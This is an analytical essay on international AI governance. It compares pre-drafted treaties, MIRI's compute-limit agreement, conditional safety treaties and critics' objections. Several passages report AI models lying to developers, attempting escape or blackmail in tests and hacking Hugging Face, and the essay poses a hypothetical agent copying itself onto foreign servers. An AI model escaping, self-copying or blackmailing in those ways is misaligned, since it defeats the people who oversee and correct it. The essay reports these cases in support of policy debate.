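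This is good evidence that drafts save time. It also shows that an agreement can succeed even when countries are not harmed equally, since one country had caused the accident and some of the others suffered much more than the rest. But the political change mattered as much as the drafts. The American expert recalled that his government had made a proposal in 1981 and that states had not been ready for such conventions until the previous few months. The duty they accepted in 1986 was also light, since reporting an accident causes a government only some embarrassment, whereas limits on AI training would cost companies a great deal of money and might make a country lose its lead.

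### The attacks of 2001 and the terrorist financing treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism in December 1999. States that joined had to make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist attacks. Only four states joined before 11 September 2001, and another 22 joined between then and the treaty's entry into force, according to UN News' *UN treaty to curb financing for terrorism comes into force*.

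Without waiting for the rest, the UN Security Council passed *Resolution 1373 (2001)* on 28 September, 17 days after the attacks, in a meeting that lasted three minutes. The resolution required every UN member to criminalize the financing of terrorism, in terms very close to the convention's, and to freeze terrorists' assets. It also called on states to join the convention as soon as possible.

The Council changed the provisions it borrowed. The resolution bound all states at once, including those that had not joined the convention. Unlike the convention, which defined the attacks it covered, the resolution did not define terrorism, so each government could apply its own definition. The Council also added reporting duties and, as Security Council Report's *S/RES/1373* explains, a committee to monitor compliance.

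This is the fastest of the cases and the least likely to work for AI. The Council could act because none of its five veto-holding permanent members had to give up something it valued. A limit on training frontier models would fall mainly on the United States and China, and either could veto it.

India proposed a comprehensive convention on terrorism in 1996, and diplomats were negotiating it at the UN when the attacks happened. Governments have still not adopted it, mainly because they disagree about who counts as a terrorist. The 1999 convention avoided most of that dispute by covering only the financing of terrorism. So even a huge shock may not get a draft adopted if governments disagree about its central term.

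### The Kigali Amendment

Wilkinson and colleagues give the agreement to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as their example of an off-the-shelf text. Manufacturers adopted these gases for refrigerators and air conditioners after the Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. HFCs do almost no harm to ozone but warm the climate strongly. The United States led work on a complete draft amendment, which was ready years before governments adopted a version of it in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016.

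The first formal proposals dated from 2009, so adoption took about seven years. The final agreement kept the central idea, a gradual cut in production and use under the existing protocol, but the timetable changed a good deal because India and other developing countries wanted more time. Most developing countries were allowed to start later than rich ones, and a smaller group that included India and several Gulf states could start later still. Informal talks alongside the official negotiations let governments try out such compromises without committing themselves.

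The amendment shows that a draft can survive several years of refusal if its sponsors keep presenting it and governments keep meeting. It is not evidence that a crisis makes governments adopt a draft prepared in advance, because no sudden disaster preceded it. Wilkinson and colleagues say the early draft led to a faster agreement. That may be right, but there is no way to know how long the governments would have taken without it.

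In all three cases, an institution with the authority to adopt the text already existed: the IAEA's conference, the Security Council and the regular meeting of the Montreal Protocol's members. In the Chernobyl case, IAEA staff also wrote the working drafts. None of the cases shows what happens to a finished text when no institution is responsible for it. All three are also successes, and drafts that were never adopted are harder to find and count.

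### A ready-drafted AI protocol, clause by clause

Suppose an AI agent belonging to a company in one country copies itself onto rented servers in two others. Engineers delete the copies they find but cannot be sure they have found them all. Governments want to know what happened, and some want companies to stop training more capable models until they find out.

A protocol for such a case could have two modules that governments could adopt together or separately. One would require states to report serious incidents, and the other would temporarily limit large training runs. The reporting module could follow the structure of the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which has articles on scope, notification, the agency's functions and the information a state must provide. The module limiting training runs has no close precedent.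 The table shows one possible version.

| Clause | What drafters could settle now | What must stay blank |
|---|---|---|
| **Module 1: reporting incidents** | | |
| Events covered | Loss of control of a model, theft of a model, and any incident that leads a government to order a system offline | Kinds of accident that nobody has foreseen |
| Who reports | The developer's home state, and the state where the computers are | Nothing |
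| Deadline | First notice within 24 hours, then regular updates | Nothing |
| Contents | Time, system, suspected cause, copies still at large, steps taken | The technical format |
| Recipient | A contact point in each state that answers day and night | The international office that collects the reports |
| Military systems | Permission to report | Any duty to report |
| **Module 2: limiting training** | | |
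| Training runs covered | How to count the computation a run uses | The limit |
| Duration | 90 days, after which the limit lapses unless members renew it | Nothing |
| Exceptions | How a company applies for one | Which projects qualify |
| Checking | Company declarations, compared with records of chips and electricity use | Inspectors' access to data centres and model weights |
| Breaches | Publication of the findings | Penalties |
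| Entry into force | Three states for Module 1; for Module 2, every state on a list of those with frontier developers | The states on the list |

The third kind of event in the first row adapts an idea from the Chernobyl talks. According to the IAEA record, the Dutch expert argued that a country should have to tell its neighbours about any accident serious enough to set off a large emergency response at home. A test like this leaves a government less room to decide that its own accident was unimportant.

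The limit on training must stay blank because any number soon goes out of date. In October 2023 the Biden administration told companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any known model had needed. Developers passed that level within about two years. Drafters could instead write a formula, such as a fixed share of the largest run any company had declared before the incident. If that run had used 4 × 10²⁷ calculations and governments chose one half, the limit would be 2 × 10²⁷. Governments would still have to choose the share during the emergency, and the formula would work only if companies had been declaring their runs beforehand.

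The modules have different rules on entry into force because a few countries can usefully exchange reports, whereas a pause in training needs both the United States and China. The first module copies the Chernobyl conventions, which needed only three states to take effect. Drafters could also copy a clause that lets states apply the protocol provisionally between signing and ratifying it.

Most of the important blanks are in the second module, on a pause. It still leaves open how strict the pause should be, who may check compliance and what happens to a country that breaks it. In the first module, on reporting, drafters could settle almost everything except how to treat military systems and which office receives the reports, and governments could provide that office by founding a modest body. Preparation would therefore save more time on reporting, which governments would find easiest to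 accept anyway, than on a pause.

### Objections and replies

**Drafts fit the last crisis.** The IAEA stepped up its work on emergencies after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to *The IAEA Emergency Response System*. Its 1985 guidelines were written mainly for plants near borders. As a practical test, they called for a warning when a plant's emergency planning zone extended into a neighbouring country. Chernobyl was hundreds of kilometres from any foreign country, so this test would not have required a warning, even though the radiation reached much of Europe. Similarly, a protocol for escaped models might be of little use in an accident involving a model that hospitals and banks already relied on, because pausing training would not fix it.

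However, the guidelines also contained a broader definition, which the negotiators of 1986 kept when they dropped the narrow test. If an agreement is drafted in modules, governments can likewise adopt the reporting duty and leave out a training limit that does not suit the case. Drafters would still have to prepare for several kinds of accident, which means more work for a small number of experts.

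**Rivals will bring their own texts.** Companies have more staff for this than safety advocates do. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States and thinks industry is better placed to use a crisis. China and the other members of WAICO could also prepare a draft. Governments therefore have good reason to prepare, since a government without its own text would have to choose among other people's. But rival drafts could also slow agreement, because governments that have defended them for years may find it harder to compromise than governments starting from notes. Joint drafting, as American and Soviet experts did in 1984, is probably the best answer. American and Chinese experts could write the reporting module together without committing either government to adopt it.

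**Haste produces bad law.** India's expert said in 1986 that the notification convention had "congenital defects" because it did not require reports of accidents with nuclear weapons. A month later, according to the IAEA record, a delegate at the conference that adopted the two conventions pointed out that neither dealt with preparing for accidents. Resolution 1373 left terrorism undefined and has no end date. Advocates of preparation reply that these flaws are a reason to write the text earlier, when there is time to find mistakes.

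That reply works only if outsiders can read and criticize the draft before the emergency. A secret draft could make things worse, because officials could present something they already wanted as the answer to a new problem when nobody had time to object. Publishing the draft would reduce this danger, and so would an expiry date like the one in the training module. Wilkinson and colleagues want similar safeguards for national emergency powers, including scrutiny by courts.

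**A draft needs a sponsor.** A think tank can write an excellent protocol and still have nobody to propose it. The IAEA's model agreements of 1967 had little effect for a decade. After Chernobyl, Australia helped to launch the negotiations within weeks, and West Germany pressed for special meetings of the IAEA's board and conference. In gabsherm's American examples, too, the laws that passed came out of relationships inside government.

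Some countries are already possible sponsors of a draft agreement on AI. Singapore has proposed a framework convention, and Finland and Norway led the September declaration in favour of binding oversight. Singapore or the Nordic pair could publish a reporting module now and ask the UN's Global Dialogue to discuss it, as Wilkinson and colleagues suggest for early drafts in general. The sponsor would have to keep revising the text, because technical terms go out of date much faster in AI than in nuclear safety. A new government in the sponsoring country might also lose interest before an emergency came.

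## The case for strong powers from the start

Starting small and drafting agreements in advance both depend on a crisis changing governments' minds in time. Advocates of strong powers from the start doubt that a crisis will come in time, or that governments will understand it if it does. They want binding limits on the most capable AI before anyone builds it.

### Why warnings may go unheeded

The best-known version of this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the book's website, they advise against waiting for a disaster to prompt governments to act.

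One argument for strong powers from the start is that the danger may not grow in visible steps. The harm AI causes would not rise in proportion to its progress towards superintelligence. By 2025 models had lied to their developers, and in laboratory tests some had tried to escape or to blackmail people. Around 2010, some people had expected such behaviour to alarm everyone, but the public was mostly unconcerned, because models did these things only occasionally and in artificial tests, and because developers had reasons to play them down.

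Governments could still draw the wrong lesson from a disaster big enough to alarm everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people could not defeat a hostile superintelligence, so any disaster that serves as a warning will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Suppose a terrorist tricks a chatbot into helping to design a deadly virus. AI companies might then argue for faster AI development, either because the real danger was terrorists and the world needed better AI to fight pandemics, or because a smarter chatbot would have seen through the trick.

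Engineers might also be unable to explain what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. But when an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. This is a problem for a narrow body too, because its staff would collect incident reports partly to learn why accidents happen, and they might be able to count and compare incidents without learning what caused them.

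Yudkowsky and Soares also point to COVID-19, since experts could not rule out that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. That possibility might have been reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses, but governments had not done so by August 2025, and the subject had become more political. A shock can also provoke a drastic response against the wrong target. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some American officials had already wanted to do. A minor AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in many governments had prepared for it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also favor preparation, but they urge governments to act on the warnings they already have.

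### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that models had broken out of testing environments.

This time the incidents drew public warnings. The UN's scientific panel said that safeguards were "unravelling", and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient". Yudkowsky and Soares had wrongly predicted that further escape attempts would not be news. But the incidents led to speeches and a declaration, not binding limits. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure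 of incidents, which is close to the agenda of a narrow body.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) for a prohibition now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Supporters of a modest start could say that governments are now willing to discuss much more than before, but Miotti draws the opposite conclusion from that.

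### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a possible prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The main rules would depend on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
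| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ spent on further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits would set AI development back. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, which is a hundredth of the Biden administration's reporting threshold. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

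Governments would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Within 120 days, they would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At an optimistic but realistic speed, they perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so they would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Training a forbidden model on an unmonitored cluster of that size would therefore be very slow. In the declared buildings, inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would show whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

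The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea". Each year, the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to about a third of what it was the year before. After five years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what now takes about 243 (3⁵) times as many, so the limit would do little to restrain AI abilities. Governments would therefore restrict work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. They would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. Even so, the restriction on research is the least certain part of the plan, because a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach without being noticed.

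### How the draft's rules could change

The head of the coalition's technical body could change the limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues see the vetoes as protection against pressure to relax the rules. However, a veto would also let either government end an emergency tightening after 30 days by blocking its approval.

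The same difficulty affects inspections of suspected secret sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies. Even a body with these powers would depend on the two governments continuing to agree.

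If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, even one that had never joined, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes global control of AI, warns that reducing one existential risk can create another, such as war. The draft requires any attack to be proportionate and forbids annexation, but those promises would do little to reassure a nuclear-armed government whose data centres were the target.

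### Why its supporters would not wait

Scher and colleagues argue that AI becomes harder to control the longer governments wait, which is a reason not to start modestly. Before a dangerous model exists, governments need to control only training. Once a company has trained one, they must also control who runs it and for what purpose, which requires more intrusive checks. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places and governments may build secret data centres. A body that waited for a crisis would need stronger powers than one founded today, and would find them harder to use.

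This argument is strongest if the simpler agreement is still possible. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer. But companies now use AI in their own research. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, wants to halt "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones. If that process is already well under way, limits on training alone may no longer be enough.

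### The Red Lines call

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is much less detailed. Its signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning things they would forbid outright. An opinion piece carried by ArcaMax gives the use of AI for nuclear war as an example. More than 200 people signed the call in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

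Governments can accept a ban of this kind more easily than a limit on training when it covers something they don't want to do anyway. In 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. But such a ban can be harder to verify than a limit on training, because inspectors can count chips, while a forbidden behaviour may show up only in a test or after it has done damage.

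Transformer expected the call to have little effect on actual rules, largely because of American opposition. Türk asked for international red lines again in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). With less than four weeks of the year left, governments still have not agreed on any.

Two of the signatories, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, have experience of international institutions, as CoinGeek notes. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü led the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson also chaired The Elders, a group of former leaders, when it declared that the AI industry could not be left to regulate itself.

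The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Üzümcü used to lead, is a better model for a strong AI body than the World Health Organization, because the chemical weapons treaty gave it inspectors and a ban to enforce from the beginning. Its members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. However, many of those governments no longer wanted the weapons they were giving up, whereas the leading countries very much want advanced AI. Robinson and Üzümcü support red lines, which puts them closer to those who want strong powers from the start than to those who would settle for an advisory body, but does not commit them to anything like MIRI's limits.

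### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

As a middle option, governments could accept strong duties now but stop development only if the risk becomes too high. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed such a treaty in TIME after the November 2024 US election. Members, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Development of less capable systems and single-task AI could continue.

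Scholefield, Martin and Barten set out the procedure in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). A national AI safety institute would test any model whose training exceeded a set number of calculations. It would repeat the tests at intervals during development and could inspect the model's inner workings. If the institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the company pause. Unlike a ready-drafted protocol, this treaty would already be in force when the danger appeared. A test result would trigger the pause, so nobody would need to wait for a disaster.

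Scholefield and colleagues would also let the institutes set the number of calculations that brings a model under the treaty. Earlier proposals would start controls anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range.

The essay in TIME suggests that a developer could go ahead if it showed that its model had less than a 0.002 per cent chance a year of causing loss of control, which the essay describes as the safety threshold for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator's goal for serious damage to a reactor core, which is 0.01 per cent a year, five times as high. A limit for each model would also allow the total risk to add up. If 20 models each ran at the limit for ten years and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 0.4 per cent.

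Measuring the risk is harder still. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty would require institutes to be convinced that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk, but would require governments to order a pause when institutes determined that it did. Many models could fall between these two standards because nobody could show that they were either safe or dangerous. The treaty would need to make developers explicitly responsible for proving safety. Otherwise, companies would have an incentive to argue that the evidence was unclear.

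The institutes are public bodies, independent of the companies but not of their governments. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine the inner workings only of models developed in its own country. The American and Chinese institutes would then each judge their own country's models, and each government would hope not to be the one that has to stop. Scholefield and colleagues noted in 2025 that China had no official institute, although five Chinese organizations did similar work. They suggest that an international institution could carry out some inspections, which would reduce suspicion but require both governments to admit outsiders.

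Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the public and governments may respond only to actual harm. They therefore want companies to report incidents straight away, so that evidence builds up before a treaty is possible.

### Whether the United States and China would sign

No version of these agreements would work without the two countries that lead in AI. The R Street Institute argues that no major power will agree to hold back its AI while its adversaries may be advancing theirs, openly or in secret.

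President Trump's latest statements support that view. In July 2026 he said that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period", as quoted in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026). At the UN in September, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre.

The clearest evidence of China's preference is WAICO, which has no power to license or inspect. Wilkinson and colleagues do not think China could accept intrusive inspections, and MIRI's draft would give inspectors access to the code and data for every training run above 10²² calculations, and to the finished model on request. China might find a halt easier to accept in one respect, because it would give up the American lead, as Scher and colleagues admit.

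Advocates of strong powers reply that governments can change their minds quickly, as they did after Chernobyl. Rivals have also accepted strict limits on things they valued. Under a 1922 naval treaty, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to 13 years of inspections at former missile factories. But governments that change their minds do not always reach a treaty quickly. The 1991 agreement to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons followed nine years of on-and-off negotiation.

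This reply is also hard to reconcile with the argument about warnings. If governments usually change their minds because of a shock, advocates of strong powers need a clear warning as much as anyone else does. Scher and colleagues hope that explaining the danger will be enough, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone and leaders who understood this would have a selfish reason to sign. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also thinks that a shared threat might bring the two governments together, but he favours a light compact on definitions, minimum safeguards and joint responses over heavy regulation.

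Another argument for strong powers is that asking for little at first can limit what is achieved later. Governments that have agreed to share incident reports can tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and campaigners may find it harder to ask for more. Aguirre therefore welcomes talk of pacing and coordination but asks every country to adopt licensing, make executives criminally liable and shut unsafe companies out of its market. Countries could do all this without waiting for the United States to sign an agreement. But a company shut out of a small market could still train what it liked at home, so the approach would need the European Union or another large market. Asking for a great deal can also fail, as it did at the Copenhagen climate talks.

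Scher and colleagues sketch a way to reach the full agreement in stages. The American and Chinese leaders first make a joint declaration. The two countries then exchange confidential information about their most dangerous systems and give notice of large training runs. Next they test ways of verifying limits, and finally they adopt the full agreement. The early steps resemble those that supporters of a narrow body favor. But Chesterman and Hall would begin with a coalition that might include neither country, while Scher and colleagues begin with those two and work toward limits that MIRI has already put in writing.

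## The case against founding a global body now

Some critics oppose founding any general AI body now, whether weak or strong. They argue partly that it is too early, because governments do not yet agree on what they want from such a body. Their other objections would still apply in ten years. One organization may be the wrong tool for so many different problems, and it may be impossible to inspect AI the way the IAEA inspects nuclear plants.

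### Institutions before a bargain

The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the fullest argument about timing in his March 2025 essay, *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He argues that clever institutional design cannot replace a change in rivals' interests. Advocates of a body with strong powers cite the 1922 naval treaty as proof that rivals can accept strict limits, but Leicht notes that the naval arms race had by then outlasted the First World War by four years, despite its cost. Talks succeeded only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

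He sees no such change for AI. As Wilkinson and colleagues also argue, the United States does not need a treaty to regulate its own companies. It might want other countries' help with export controls or military bases, but it has become unwilling to make even small concessions to allies in return. The United States would be suspicious of every participant in a Chinese initiative, and few countries want to risk their access to American chips and models. Middle powers could not lead either, because their governments know less about AI than the American and Chinese governments they would be trying to constrain.

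Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht cites an American plan to sort countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips. If foreign ministries had understood the stakes, he argues, India would have fought its place in the second tier and the European Union would have protested at being split between tiers. He saw little sign of either. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UN's more recent consultations before its Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A general body that governments designed today might therefore spend most of its effort on access to AI, as WAICO probably will.

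Even a good agreement could go out of date during the talks. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets. Once AI became a political issue, ministers and heads of government took over from officials and reopened earlier compromises, and the act almost failed. AI has kept advancing just as quickly since then. According to the UN's scientific panel, as Tanner and colleagues summarize it, AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold during a two-year negotiation.

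Leicht would give up on building institutions in advance and prepare instead for what he calls "a posteriori" governance, meaning narrow deals that leaders strike after something has happened. The trigger might be a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, or an arms race that has become too expensive for the leading countries. He expects many such moments, each leading to action on one problem. Until then, he wants experts to brief governments that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, and to keep proposals "in the drawer". These would be smaller than the off-the-shelf treaties that Chatham House recommends, so that leaders at a crisis meeting could take one useful piece and leave the rest.

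His main example is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, a narrow, single-country deal that the United States, China and Russia all backed. Supporters of an early body can use the same example against him. The IAEA, which was by then 58 years old, checked whether Iran was complying, so the negotiators could concentrate on the bargain without having to create an inspectorate as well.

Leicht concedes that crises leave little time to build new channels, that the peacemakers at Versailles in 1919 sidelined their experts with disastrous results, and that the Iran deal did not last. He also wants someone to keep middle powers informed before a crisis, which a narrow body could do. He accepts that temporary treaties sometimes lead to broader institutions, so his objection is mostly to the order of events. It is strongest against a body that needs a difficult treaty, and weaker against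 one that a few governments could start with a short statement, as they did with the network of testing institutes.

### Several institutions instead of one

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick doubt a single agency for a different reason. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), they expect a regime complex to govern AI, meaning a set of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way. The climate convention, the Montreal Protocol, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, several funds and the G20 all deal with parts of the problem, and their members differ.

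Klein and Patrick think this suits AI because the tasks have little in common. Summarizing research, sharing the benefits of AI and limiting its military use require different experts and members. Every government can take part in summarizing research, but a small group with the relevant technology may have to begin limiting military use. Informal institutions can also start work without a treaty, and governments can write the institutions' norms into law later. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that only a distributed network can keep up with the technology.

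After a crisis, each organization in such a system would expand its own mandate a little. If an AI agent copied itself across borders and disrupted banks and hospitals, for example, the testing institutes could add a test for self-copying, the Financial Stability Board could revise its advice on banks' AI suppliers, and the UN panel could publish a special brief. A government that blocked one of these changes could not stop the others, which is an advantage over a single body in which one veto might block everything.

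But small extensions might not add up to a strong power. No existing organization inspects AI data centres, so governments that wanted inspections after the crisis would still have to decide who should do them. Gaps could also go unnoticed, because the banks' regulators and the testing institutes would each have part of the evidence and neither would be responsible for combining it.

Klein and Patrick admit that a regime complex has no central coordinator. They suggest that governments agree on shared principles at the outset, which would help with routine work but give no guidance in an emergency. The G20 could coordinate the emergency response, as it did in the 2008 financial crisis, since both the United States and China belong to it. The UN's Global Dialogue includes every government, but it may not continue after its second meeting.

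A modest body could fill this gap by receiving incident reports, passing each one to the organization best able to act on it, and telling governments when no organization could. It would need no authority over the other organizations. Klein and Patrick accept that some tasks may require new institutions, so their argument against one agency for everything doesn't rule out a narrow one.

Their second worry, that countries can leave a forum they dislike for another or set up their own, is harder to answer. Rivals such as the United States and China are especially likely to do this. China already has WAICO, and by August 2026 the United States had brought 24 signatories into Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, according to Tanner and colleagues. A new body could become one more forum for governments to choose from. To avoid this, its founders would need to give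 it a task that both groups find useful, most likely incident reporting.

### Whether AI can be supervised like nuclear material

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely. He said that governments may keep their most advanced work secret, and that AI has a great many users, serves both civilian and military purposes, spreads quickly and can be built into all kinds of systems. He considered a comprehensive ban practically impossible to verify.

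AI models are harder to inspect than nuclear material. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which a country can produce only in specialized plants, where inspectors can measure how much material goes in and how much comes out. A trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. The same model can also help a student do homework or an attacker break into a computer system, so an inspector who sees it running learns little about its purpose.

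Many scholars share these doubts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits, including the difficulty of monitoring software, the large role of private companies, and the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement. They also note that no event has united governments about the danger of AI as Hiroshima did about the atomic bomb.

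The best reply is that inspectors could monitor the hardware. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Hatz cites Baker, who thinks that if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance, the problem could become no harder than those they have already managed in nuclear arms control. The hardware is also concentrated in a few countries. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent, according to the UN panel's figures in Tanner and colleagues. MIRI's draft agreement relies on counting chips for this reason.

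The reply works much better for training models than for using them. As Hatz notes, chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and the release of a model's weights has no equivalent in the nuclear field. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model, and counting the chips in large data centres will not undo the release. An agency might therefore supervise the creation of new frontier models but have little control over those already in circulation.

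The difficulty of verification would not prevent a narrow body from doing its first tasks, since it would not inspect anything. An essay in UN Today calls verification close to impossible but still recommends that major powers agree on risk thresholds, testing standards and incident reporting, and build up the arrangement step by step. The difficulty matters more for the body's later growth. If nobody can check whether companies are obeying a limit, a crisis might persuade governments to adopt one without giving the body any means of enforcing it. This is an objection to the idea itself, and more political will would not remove it.

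Supporters of an early body could answer that verification research takes years and that a modest organization could begin it now. Monitoring chips also becomes less useful as training methods get more efficient, so if hardware inspection can work at all, governments have more reason to prepare for it soon than to wait.

### National rules, bilateral agreements and company standards first

National governments already have the power to make a company obey, which an international body would lack. In June 2026 Anthropic briefly withdrew two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department ordered it to restrict foreign access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). National institutions can also develop expertise before they try to agree on common methods. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards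 for advanced AI* recommends building strong national testing centres first and then connecting them in a network.

However, the same episode shows the weakness of relying on national rules. The American order restricted foreigners' access to the models, and other countries had no say in it. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the United States must set credible standards at home if it is to lead abroad. But he adds that failures could do harm far beyond the country where a model was developed, and he wants work on national and global standards to go ahead together. So this is an argument about priorities, and it gives governments no reason to put off a body that would collect other countries' incident reports.

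Agreements between the United States and China have the advantage of including the two countries that matter most. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the talks to an exchange of technical practices on matters such as cybersecurity and unreliable systems, leaving out export controls and avoiding anything like an arms-control negotiation.

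The first official AI talks between the United States and China, held in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The new channel may do better, but it will not oblige either country to warn others. An accident in an American or Chinese laboratory could harm Kenya or Brazil, whose governments might learn of it from the news. Supporters of an early body would keep the channel and add a wider one. Europe's agreements on nuclear emergencies before and after Chernobyl suggest that the two are compatible.

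Company standards could start soonest. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering a self-regulatory body for AI safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026). Their engineers know the systems better than diplomats do. But companies that write their own rules can relax them when a competitor pulls ahead. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) therefore recommends that governments accept the companies' help, take part in writing the standards along with civil society, and make them enforceable.

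Sam Altman's proposal of July 2026 combines several of these approaches. In the Financial Times, he called for a US-led international forum that would set standards and provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks. Governments and independent experts would take part. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology, and the forum would check the commercial pressure to race. Altman modelled the idea on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA. In September, OpenAI also proposed that national safety institutes help set standards through the US government's testing centre and that countries classify incidents in the same way, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*.

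Altman disagrees with Chesterman and Hall mainly about who should lead an early international body, rather than whether to found one. American leadership would bring in the country with most of the frontier developers, which Chesterman and Hall's coalition might lack, and access to the best models would give other countries a reason to join. That reason is weaker for a country that can make do with an open-weight Chinese model. SiliconANGLE also points out that the forum would struggle to verify whether a company was following its rules.

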